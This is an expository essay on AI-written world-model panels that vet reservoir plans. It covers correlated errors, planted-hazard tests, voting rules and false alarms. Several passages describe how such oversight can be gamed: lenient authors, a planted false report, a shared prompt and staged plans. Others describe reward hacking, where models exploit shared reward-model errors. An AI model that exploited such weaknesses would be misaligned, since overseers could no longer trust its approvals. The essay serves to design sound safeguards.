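Programming studies measure joint failures directly. When Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment with AI coding agents, they obtained 48 programs that passed the entrance test. They focused on majority voting, but their results also show how groups would perform if a group failed only when all its programs failed. The counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests out of a million, and that the programs shared almost no other failures. The table compares averages over all possible groups of these programs with the averages for the students' programs in the original experiment.

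| Programs in the group | AI-written: tests per million on which all fail | Student-written: tests per million on which all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 | 702 |
| 2 | 57 | 13 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.1 |

A single AI-written program failed less often than a single student's program, but three AI-written programs failed together about 18 times as often as three students' programs. The tests were not identical. Many of the 48 AI-written programs also came from one model working in different programming languages, so a more varied selection might have failed together less often.

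The average of 20 also comes from two very different outcomes. In about 95% of the groups of three, at least one program was right on every test. In the other 5%, all three failed on all 419 tests, so the second and third programs gave no protection.

The main shared mistake was in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be very large even though the points are close together. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed any test, so any group that included at least one of them would have been safe. A regulator could not have known this without the tests.

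Nogueira and colleagues tested which kinds of variety help. They had twelve language models solve 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages with three styles of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. They then combined programs by majority vote and compared the improvement in reliability with what independent failures would have produced. For groups of three, the results were:

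| What the researchers varied | Share of the possible improvement when it was the same | Share when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Ten copies of one language model with ten different prompts would make a poor panel. Using different language models is better, but still gives less than half the benefit that independent authors would. No combination beat the strongest model alone, partly because the combinations used majority voting. When a plan must pass under every world model, adding a weaker author can cause good plans to be rejected but can't let through a bad plan that the others would reject.

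Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures coincide more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, which would be worrying for a panel that has to judge extreme floods. The true difference is probably small, though. Their similarity score rises from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, but there were about twice as many edge-case tests. If the underlying correlation stays the same, the score grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests, so the extra tests alone would raise it to about 3.0.

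In this study, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, whereas Kim, Goel and their colleagues found the opposite. A likely reason is that weaker models share simple mistakes, such as slow algorithms, which stronger models avoid. Multiple-choice questions also give every model the same plausible wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in many ways. It isn't clear which pattern errors in world models would follow.

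### World models written from one brief

No published study appears to measure how often AI-written world models miss the same hazard. The closest, *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), asked five language models to turn the same descriptions into formal world models with players, states, actions and probabilities.

Nine of the descriptions were of simple games for which the researchers had written a reference model. The language models wrote 135 versions. Of these, 134 ran correctly and 28 matched the reference. Some mismatches were harmless, since one author may split a state that another leaves whole. Others were mistakes. For one game, Claude Opus 5 added bid levels that the description had ruled out and produced a model with 101 states.

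The match depended more on the game than on the language model, and all five models did badly on the two hardest games. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this pattern when some cases are harder than others. But poor matches don't show whether the five models made the same mistake. Djaffal and colleagues also did not test how the differences would affect a plan.

In open-ended situations, such as sharing scarce resources, omission was the more common error. Across nine of these scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol's world models contained 21% of the expected features, those of three other systems contained between 30% and 38%, and Claude Opus 5's contained 72%. If these are the chances that each author includes a given feature, and their omissions are independent, the first four would all omit it 23% of the time, and all five would omit it 6% of the time. Both figures would be higher if the authors tend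 to overlook the same things. Claude Opus 5 also added the most features that the reference did not call for, so the author that would prevent the most misses might also cause the most false alarms.

Some of the models would be hard to use on a panel because they leave out chance events. Of the 11 valid open-ended models from Claude Opus 5, 10 included chance events, compared with 1 of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Without them, a model can give a fixed plan only a 0% or 100% chance of harm. The reservoir's threshold of 0.01 would then have no real meaning, and a hazard with a 5% chance would count as either certain or impossible.

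### Reward models and the lowest score

Developers already use something like the unanimity rule when they train language models. A *reward model* stands in for human judgement during training by scoring the language model's answers. If training optimises hard enough for these scores, the language model learns to give answers that score well but people would not like.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested a defence against overoptimization, in which answers score higher on a reward model while their actual quality falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, they trained several reward models and, in one version, gave each answer the lowest of their scores. A larger reward model stood in for the human judge. Overoptimization almost disappeared when they used this score to choose the best of many candidate answers. Using it to train the language model reduced overoptimization,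 and adding a mild penalty for drifting too far from the original model prevented it.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023. They found that ensembles of reward models worked better when the members had separate *pretraining* than when they differed only in the random choices made during the last stage of training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem, because all its members shared some errors, and the language model learned to exploit them.

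These results are a reason not to use several fine-tuned copies of one language model to write a panel's world models. They also suggest that a panel's miss rate may be much higher on plans that an AI system has optimised to pass than on ordinary plans.

### Making the authors differ

The best-supported remedy is to use AI authors from different developers, though its effect is moderate. The regulator can increase the effect by choosing systems whose failures have overlapped least in tests. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the least similar pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the improvement that independent failures would have given groups of three, compared with 44% for mixed groups in general.

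Giving each author slightly different data does little to make their errors less similar. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained eight models to predict Californian house prices and withheld a different variable from each. The models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, because the remaining variables contained much of the same information. Leaving a different five years out of each flood author's record would probably also leave their errors correlated. Training the language models on separate text would be a bigger change, but it is hard to arrange because, as Spiro notes, all the major ones train on large parts of the public internet.

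Using different methods may help more. When Li and colleagues trained small image classifiers, two convolutional networks (a kind designed for images) made similar errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other methods. The training sets were small and the study did not aim for accurate classifiers, so this is modest support for mixing methods. On a reservoir panel, one model could calculate flows from rainfall, terrain and the physics of water instead of fitting a curve to past floods. It would not share the curve's errors, but it would still omit the upstream dam if its author left it out. If a language model chooses the hazards for every model, adding a physics-based model does not make the choice of hazards any more independent.

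Human authors may differ more from each other than AI systems do, but they may also have the same biases as AI systems, which learned from human writing. Spiro compared the average errors of human and AI forecasters across five topics, using questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, and found a correlation of 0.87. Five topics are too few to rely on, but the result is a reason not to assume that a human will notice what AI systems miss. The benefit of including a human author could also disappear if that person asks a chatbot for a list of hazards before starting work. Metaculus forecasts tended to move towards the models' views after ChatGPT's release, but they were also moving towards the true outcomes. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the forecasts. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated,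 and Metaculus users are unusually skilled.

The regulator could also reward authors for finding failures. Paying for every rejected plan would encourage false alarms, so she should pay only when an author includes a hazard that the other models omit and an independent engineer confirms that it is real. None of these studies tested such a reward. For an AI author, the equivalent would be a training objective or an instruction. An instruction is easier to provide, but asking for unconventional programs made hardly any difference in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment.

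### Planting hazards

To measure how often the AI authors miss the same hazard, the regulator can plant hazards herself. She takes the records for an invented reservoir and adds evidence of a hazard, such as an inspector's letter about cracks in a dam upstream. Each author builds one model from the records with the letter and, in a separate session, another from the records without it. The verifier then checks the same plan under both models.

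The test needs the second version because an author can reject a dangerous plan for the wrong reason. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes this problem in software. Three language models wrote formal specifications for programs that contained known errors, so a faithful specification should have made the program fail verification. Many programs did fail, but often because the specification was wrong or too complicated for the checker. In the reservoir test, an author who rejects the plan both with and without the letter has not shown that she found the cracks. If the plan is safe without the letter, rejecting that version is also a false alarm.

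Suppose the regulator plants 200 hazards, and each of three AI authors misses 40 of them. If the misses were independent, the three authors would have about 1.6 missed hazards in common. She finds that they have 16 in common, or 8% of those planted. Under the shared-blind-spot formula, about 7.8% of the planted hazards are in a shared blind spot, and each author misses about 13% of the rest. A fourth author of the same kind would hardly help. With 200 tests, the true rate of shared misses could reasonably be anywhere from about 5% to 13%, still far above the 0.8% that independence predicts.

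She can then look at what the 16 hazards have in common. If most of them appear only in letters and not in tables of measurements, the next author should be good at reading letters. The test can reveal only blind spots that the person planting the hazards does not share, so engineers from other fields should plant some of the hazards. She should also use new hazards for each test, because developers could train their systems on the old ones.

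### Sharing a prompt or a source

A shared prompt can make very different authors fail together. Djaffal and colleagues gave each language model two versions of 14 descriptions, one version with the country named and one without. Naming the country changed the structure of the world models from all five systems, though a checklist of their contents showed little difference. In one case, Llama wrote a model with 8 states when the country was India and a chain of 16 when it was the United States. The study collected only one world model from each system per version, and repeated requests can differ by chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, if a few words can influence every author, a sponsor who writes the prompt may be able to influence them all at once.

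The regulator can check the brief for ambiguous wording before the authors start. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) proposes having a language model translate the same requirement into formal logic several times and using a solver to check whether the translations are equivalent. If they keep differing, the requirement probably has more than one reasonable meaning. This would catch a brief that doesn't say whether "inflow" means an hourly peak or a daily average. But if the brief clearly specifies natural inflows only, the translations would all be equivalent, and every author would still leave out the upstream dam.

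Web search creates a similar problem. Five systems from five developers may all search for the upstream dam and find the same report that its owner repaired it in 2019. If the report is wrong, all five models will represent the dam as sound, however different the systems are. The electricity company could publish such a report without contacting the authors or changing the brief.

The regulator should therefore list any documents each author found online, along with its data and software. She could then have one author rebuild its model without the report that the others relied on. If the plan fails under the rebuilt model, she knows the panel's approval depended on that one report and can send someone to inspect the dam.

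## How many safe plans the rule blocks

Testing authors with planted hazards also shows how often each one rejects a safe plan. If these false alarms are common, the unanimity rule could keep the reservoir half empty for years without protecting anyone. Each author the regulator adds to catch more dangers makes this more likely.

### What each extra model costs

Suppose each model rejects a safe plan with probability f, independently of the others. One model then passes the plan with probability 1 − f, and a panel of N models passes it with probability

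(1 − f)^N

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) analyses the two-reviewer version for organisations that choose projects. If each reviewer approves 95% of good projects, requiring both approvals lets through about 90% of them. Requiring only one lets through 99.75%, but also more bad projects.

The table uses f = 5% for safe plans. For dangerous plans, it uses the shared-blind-spot formula with the same numbers as before. All the models pass the same 2% of these plans, and each model passes 20% of the rest.

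| Models on the panel | Safe plans that pass | Dangerous plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 90% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 86% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 77% | 2.03% |
| 10 | 60% | 2.00% |

With three models instead of one, the rule blocks about 9 more safe plans in every hundred and stops about 19 more dangerous plans in every hundred, which is worthwhile in most circumstances. With five models, it blocks another 8 safe plans in every hundred and stops less than one more dangerous plan in every hundred. With ten models, it blocks another 17 or 18 safe plans in every hundred and stops about 3 more dangerous plans in every ten thousand.

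False alarms are probably correlated across models, for the same reason that misses are, so the rule probably blocks fewer safe plans than it would if they were independent. Suppose 90% of safe plans are familiar and each model rejects 1% of them, while the other 10% are unfamiliar and each model rejects 41% of them. The average false-alarm rate is still 5%, but ten models pass 81% of safe plans instead of 60%, because their rejections are concentrated on the same few plans. They pass 90% of the familiar safe plans but only 0.5% of the unfamiliar ones. If AI systems are useful mainly because they find plans nobody has tried, the average understates how much usefulness the rule removes.

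### Allowing one rejection

The obvious compromise is to approve a plan that passes under two models out of three. With the same numbers, the chance that a safe plan passes is

0.95^3 + 3 × 0.95^2 × 0.05 = 0.993

and the chance that a dangerous plan passes is

0.02 + 0.98 × (0.2^3 + 3 × 0.2^2 × 0.8) = 0.122

So two-of-three voting approves 99.3% of safe plans and about 12% of dangerous ones, compared with 86% and 2.8% under unanimity.

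A panel of five models that allows one rejection passes 97.7% of safe plans and 2.7% of dangerous ones, which beats unanimity among three on both counts. More generally, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, find that as a committee grows, the number of approvals it should require grows more slowly than the number of members. A bigger committee should therefore usually tolerate more dissent.

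The result depends heavily on their reviewers being equally good and making independent errors. In an earlier example, a fifth of dangerous plans involved the dam upstream, which authors missed 90% of the time. They missed the other dangers 15% of the time. The last column of the table shows the results of applying each rule to that example.

| Rule | Safe plans that pass | Dangerous plans that pass, 2% blind spot | Dangerous plans that pass, some involve the dam upstream |
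|---|---|---|---|
| All of 3 | 86% | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 12.2% | 24.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 2.7% | 18.5% |
| All of 5 | 77% | 2.0% | 11.8% |

Requiring four of five models to pass a plan is now worse at stopping dangerous plans than requiring all three of three. Often only one model's author has heard about the upstream dam, and the four-of-five rule approves a plan that only her model rejects.

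Allowing one rejection also weakens the guarantee, since the panel now needs two sufficient models instead of one. But if the regulator allows a fixed number of rejections, the company gains nothing by adding lenient authors, because their approvals do not cancel anyone's rejection. This protection is lost if she instead requires a fixed share of approvals, such as two thirds, because the company can then get a plan approved that two of three models reject by adding three authors whose models pass it.

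### Shutdown systems in industry

Chemical plants use sensors that shut equipment down when, say, the pressure gets too high. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, a danger signal from either of two sensors stops the plant. This corresponds to the unanimity rule, because the plant keeps running only while neither sensor signals danger. The system can fail to act when it should, or it can cause a *spurious trip*, a shutdown when nothing is wrong. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) gives illustrative figures for both.

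| Arrangement | Fails to act when needed | Spurious trips, relative to one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.3% | 1 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.14% | 2 |
| Two-out-of-two | 6.6% | 0.0006 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.43% | 0.002 |

A two-out-of-three system fails to act about three times as often as a one-out-of-two system, but it causes only about a thousandth as many spurious trips. Kenexis describes it as very popular in plants that need a high level of safety and cannot tolerate frequent shutdowns.

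The same arrangement would help a panel of world models much less. Faulty sensors get repaired, so two sensors rarely give a false signal at the same time. World models all evaluate the same plan, and nobody repairs them between evaluations. With the figures above, requiring approval from two of three models instead of all three reduces false alarms from 14% to 0.7%, a factor of 20 rather than 1,000.

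Shared causes shrink the benefit for sensors too. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give an approximate rate of spurious trips from internal faults for two-out-of-three:

6 × [(1 − β)λ]² × T + βλ

Here λ is the rate for one sensor, T is the average repair time and β is the share of false signals that have a common cause. The Kenexis figure matches this formula if its rates are per hour, repairs take three days and β is zero. If 5% of false signals had a common cause, there would be about 27 times as many spurious trips.

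Lundteigen and Rausand also show that, with a fixed number of sensors, tolerating more failures of one kind means tolerating fewer of the other. If k of n sensors must signal danger to stop the plant, the system can tolerate n − k sensors that fail to act and k − 1 that give false signals. The two numbers always add up to n − 1, so an extra sensor lets the system tolerate one more failure of one kind or the other, but not both.

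Shutting down is not always safe, either. Lundteigen and Rausand list risks such as extra stress on equipment, the hazards of starting up again and loss of confidence in the safety system, and give the example of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. Loss of confidence may be the most serious risk for a panel. If the rule keeps blocking a company's safe plans, the company has a good argument for getting around it, and politicians may agree.

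The process-industry standard IEC 61511 requires engineers to specify a spurious trip rate for each safety function, meaning how often it activates when nothing is wrong. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) notes that safety engineers are often preoccupied with failures to act and unfamiliar with spurious trip rates. To avoid the same neglect, a regulator could set an acceptable false-alarm rate for the panel, the share of safe plans it blocks, when she sets the threshold for harm. She could then measure the actual rate with test plans known to be safe.

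### When one extreme model decides

Suppose nine carefully built models estimate a plan's yearly chance of harm at 0.001 and a tenth estimates it at 0.03. If the limit falls between those figures, the rule blocks the plan despite the nine lower estimates. Critics can reasonably ask why the result should depend on the least typical model.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a group goes ahead with projects too often when any member can act alone, because the most optimistic member decides. It also describes the reverse case, in which a group goes ahead too rarely because any member can block a project, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Each world model has the same power under this rule. Too many projects can be blocked even if nobody is biased. If estimates contain random errors,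 the lowest of ten will usually be below the true value, and the gap grows with the size of the group.

One model treats each judge's estimate of a project's value as the true value plus a normally distributed error. If a project's true value is one standard deviation of that error above zero, a single judge would wrongly reject it 16% of the time, and at least one of four judges would do so about half the time. To have a 95% chance of approval, the project has to be 1.6 standard deviations above zero with one judge, 2.1 with three and 2.6 with ten. The safe plans that a unanimity rule blocks are therefore mostly those that are safe by a small margin, and a sponsor can often get such a plan approved by making it safer.

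Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group should share their evidence or take into account that each can decide alone. Someone who can block a project should consider what everyone else's approval implies. Armstrong (2016) likewise notes that people with a veto should raise their estimates of the benefit. This is sensible advice for colleagues who want the same thing, but it is risky for a panel because it resembles the reasoning that leads jurors to suppress their doubts, and it would give an author who wants to please the company a respectable excuse for leniency. If the regulator thinks that ten models together are too strict, she can publicly raise the threshold from 0.01 to 0.015, and the guarantee then holds at 0.015.

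The objection is stronger when the current situation is dangerous. Suppose the existing operating rules give the town a 0.02 chance of flooding each year and a new plan would reduce this to 0.012. The new plan still exceeds the 0.01 limit, so the panel rejects it and the operators keep the old rules. The rejection leaves the town with an 18% chance of flooding over ten years instead of 11%, even though no model was wrong.

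Defenders of the rule can reply that a rejected plan can be resubmitted next year with better evidence, whereas a town destroyed by a flood cannot be restored. If a year's delay costs €5 million in electricity and a dam failure would cost €10 billion, the delay is worthwhile whenever it reduces the chance of failure by more than 0.0005. This is a good argument for blocking a plan whose only benefit is more electricity, but a bad one for blocking repairs to a leaking dam, because the harm from waiting may be just as irreversible.

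### What caution costs learning agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, have directly measured how much agents lose by being pessimistic. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of records and cannot experiment, so designers usually make it avoid actions that the records barely cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such an agent avoids these actions even if their true value is high.

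*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two slot machines. The records cover only the first, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty plays the first machine forever, even if the second is much better. An agent that averages over its models tries the second machine and then keeps playing whichever pays more. If the second machine is worse, the agent loses a little by trying it.

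They then trained agents on ensembles of 100 learned world models and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the models disagreed. The table shows average normalised scores, where higher is better.

| Tasks | No penalty | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

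A mild penalty did not lower the score on the first group of tasks, while the heaviest lowered it by more than a quarter. The averages also hide large gains, such as on one dataset with a simulated hopping robot, where adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best of the competing conservative methods scored 83.6 on the first group, compared with 80.1 for the unpenalised agent. The researchers had tuned the other settings for the agent without a penalty, which may have made pessimism look somewhat worse than it is. A penalty for disagreement is also milder than a rule that lets the least favourable model decide, so these figures are better evidence that a panel of models would lower scores than of how much it would lower them.

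One theoretical result explains why caution sometimes sacrifices little value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) considers an agent that has a range of plausible values for each option and chooses the option with the highest lower limit. The chosen option is worth at least its own lower limit, which is at least as high as the best option's lower limit, so the agent loses no more than the width of the best option's range. For a reservoir, that loss is very small if engineers understand the best plan well, but it can be large if the best plan is new.

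Pessimism also helps when a single failure ends the episode. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) reports that more pessimistic ways of combining an ensemble's estimates greatly improved a simulated four-legged robot's results in such a task. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four cost estimates to decide whether an action is safe. The resulting agent was more conservative in the environment where its model's predictions were least accurate, which suggests that better models would make the same rule less conservative.

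*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data can become more prone to exploiting flaws in their reward when they later learn from new experience.

There are also rules between the average and the worst case. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats both as extremes of one scale, which depends on how far an imagined adversary may shift the weight towards the worst models. For a panel, one rule of this kind would compare the threshold with

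β × log(average of exp(pᵢ/β))

A large β gives roughly the average and a small β roughly the maximum. At β = 0.001, the three flood curves give 0.0114 and the reservoir plan fails. If the company adds ten authors who prefer shape 0, the figure falls to 0.0099 and the plan passes. The softer rule blocks fewer safe plans, but it again lets the company benefit from recruiting lenient authors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) does not treat any one way of combining estimates as correct in general, and notes that estimating the risk of shared errors requires information from outside the ensemble.

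### Retiring models that predict badly

A regulator who wants to keep unanimity could try to reduce false alarms by asking every author to predict next year's ordinary flows and retiring the models that get them wrong. This would remove models that are too pessimistic because they were built carelessly, but an accurate model can also fail through bad luck. If it has a 5% chance of failing each yearly test, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten years. A company that can demand extra tests, or choose which models are tested, can use that power to get rid of a strict model.

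A safer rule would be to name one rival for each model in advance and retire the model only if the data become 20 times as probable under the rival. An accurate model would then have at most a 5% chance of ever being retired, by the same share-price argument used for plausibility filters. But this test is very slow for the floods that matter. If it counts only whether inflows exceed 2,400 cubic metres per second, and none do, it takes about 260 years to retire the model with shape 0.2 in favour of the one with shape 0.

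A model that predicts ordinary flows poorly can still be the only one that includes the dam upstream. Before retiring it, the regulator should have an engineer check the unusual hazards it includes and require the replacement model to include any that are real.

### Comparing the plan with current practice

The regulator could approve a plan if no model considers it more dangerous than what the operators do now:

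pᵢ(new plan) ≤ pᵢ(current practice) for every model i

Comparing the plan with the status quo would approve the one that cuts the yearly chance of flooding from 0.02 to 0.012, as long as every model predicts an improvement. It would also prevent some far-fetched models from blocking the plan. For example, a model in which the dam fails next January whatever anyone does gives both options the same probability, so it no longer blocks the plan, but a model in which a hidden crack opens only under the new plan still blocks it.

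The comparison gives the company a reason to make current practice look bad, or to make it actually bad. If it neglects maintenance for five years, a mediocre plan will count as an improvement. And if each new plan may add 0.001 to the yearly risk of the last, ten plans in a row can add 0.01, the entire original threshold. The regulator should therefore fix the baseline at a given date, assume proper maintenance and allow no increase at all. She should also keep looking for a plan that meets the original threshold, because if the dam is already dangerous, a plan can pass the comparison and leave it dangerous.

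### Narrowing or staging the plan

A rejected plan often needs only a modest change. The reservoir plan fails because the dam can handle inflows of up to 2,400 cubic metres per second, and the curve with shape 0.2 puts the 1-in-100 flood at 2,509. If the operators keep the water slightly lower, so that the dam can handle 2,510, the plan passes under all three curves. Satisfying the strict model then means losing only the electricity given up for that extra margin, not the electricity from the whole plan. If the model's author had chosen shape 0.3, the dam would need to handle about 2,980, and the operators would lose much more electricity.

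Staging helps if the early stages provide information about the disputed hazard. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that works much like this. It draws a set of possible world models and follows only policies that meet a safety limit under every one. As the agent gathers data, the models become more alike and the rule blocks fewer policies. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agent remains safe throughout with high probability and reaches a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. They also tested it in simulation and on a real robot.

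The proof assumes a known limit on how wrong the initial model can be, and at least one policy that is safe under every model allowed at the start. It can also require a very large number of models. If each sampled model has a 1% chance of being close enough to the truth, the agent needs 299 of them to be 95% sure that at least one is. If 299 separately written models each had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a safe plan, they would together approve about one safe plan in 4.6 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but their samples become more alike as data arrive, which may not happen with separately written models.

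A sponsor can get a dangerous plan approved by splitting it into stages that each pass. If the company raises the lake in ten steps and each has a 0.009 chance of causing harm, every step meets a limit of 0.01, but the total risk is about 8.6%. The regulator has to set one limit for the whole sequence and subtract the risk of each stage from it. She should also infer little from a quiet first stage, because one season without a flood favours shape 0 over shape 0.2 by only about 1%. By then the company may have bought turbines that make it expensive to stop.

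### Letting people hear appeals

A human tribunal could approve plans that a model blocked for an absurd reason, but it would have to be extremely reliable to be worth having. Suppose it approves 80% of the safe plans that a panel of three models has blocked, and wrongly approves 10% of the dangerous ones. Overall, 97% of safe plans then get through, and so do 12.5% of dangerous plans. Requiring a plan to pass under only two of the three models does slightly better on both counts, without a tribunal. To keep the share of dangerous plans that get through below 4%, the tribunal would have to wrongly approve no more than about 1.2% of the dangerous plans it reviews.

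Appeals also favour the company, which will appeal against rejections but never against approvals. If it can appeal three times, and the tribunal has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous plan each time, a blocked dangerous plan has a 27% chance of getting through. The regulator could limit each plan to one appeal and let the town appeal against approvals. She could also restrict the tribunal to the grounds that justify removing a model, such as a mistake in units, and require a new test of the plan on the corrected model. Fewer blocked safe plans would then succeed on appeal, but the company could not win by persuading the tribunal that the risk is worth taking.

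### Requiring unanimity only for severe harms

The regulator could also reserve unanimity for plans that might cause a disaster and allow one rejection for the rest. Sah and Stiglitz give a condition for when unanimity is the best rule. Let α be the share of plans that are safe, z₁ the benefit of approving a safe plan and z₂ the loss from approving a dangerous one. If each of n reviewers approves safe plans with probability p₁ and dangerous ones with probability p₂, unanimity is best when

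(1 − α)z₂/(αz₁) ≥ (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂) × (p₁/p₂)^(n−1)

The table shows how large the loss must be, as a multiple of the benefit, before requiring unanimity is better than allowing one rejection, assuming a tenth of submitted plans are dangerous. The last column adapts the comparison to the case with the dam upstream.

| Models on the panel | Authors miss every danger 20% of the time | A fifth of dangers involve the dam upstream |
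|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 290 | 27 |
| 10 | 700,000 | 37 |

If all dangers are equally easy to notice, requiring all ten models to approve a plan makes sense only when the possible loss is extremely large, because at least two of the ten will almost certainly object to any dangerous plan that is not in a shared blind spot. If some dangers are known to only a few of the models' authors, a lone objection matters much more. A dam failure that costs 2,000 times as much as a season's electricity would justify requiring unanimity among ten models in the second case but not in the first.

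Under this arrangement, the company and the regulator will argue over which harms are severe. The company will try to show that its plan belongs in the milder category, perhaps with a world model in which a flood reaches only farmland. The regulator can base the category on facts that are hard to dispute, such as the number of people who live below the dam, instead of on a predicted flood. Where a prediction is unavoidable, she can treat the harm as severe if any model on the panel predicts that it would be. A single author can then still block a plan if her model predicts that the harm would be severe and the plan fails under it. The milder rule therefore reduces false alarms only for plans whose possible harm is not severe under any model.
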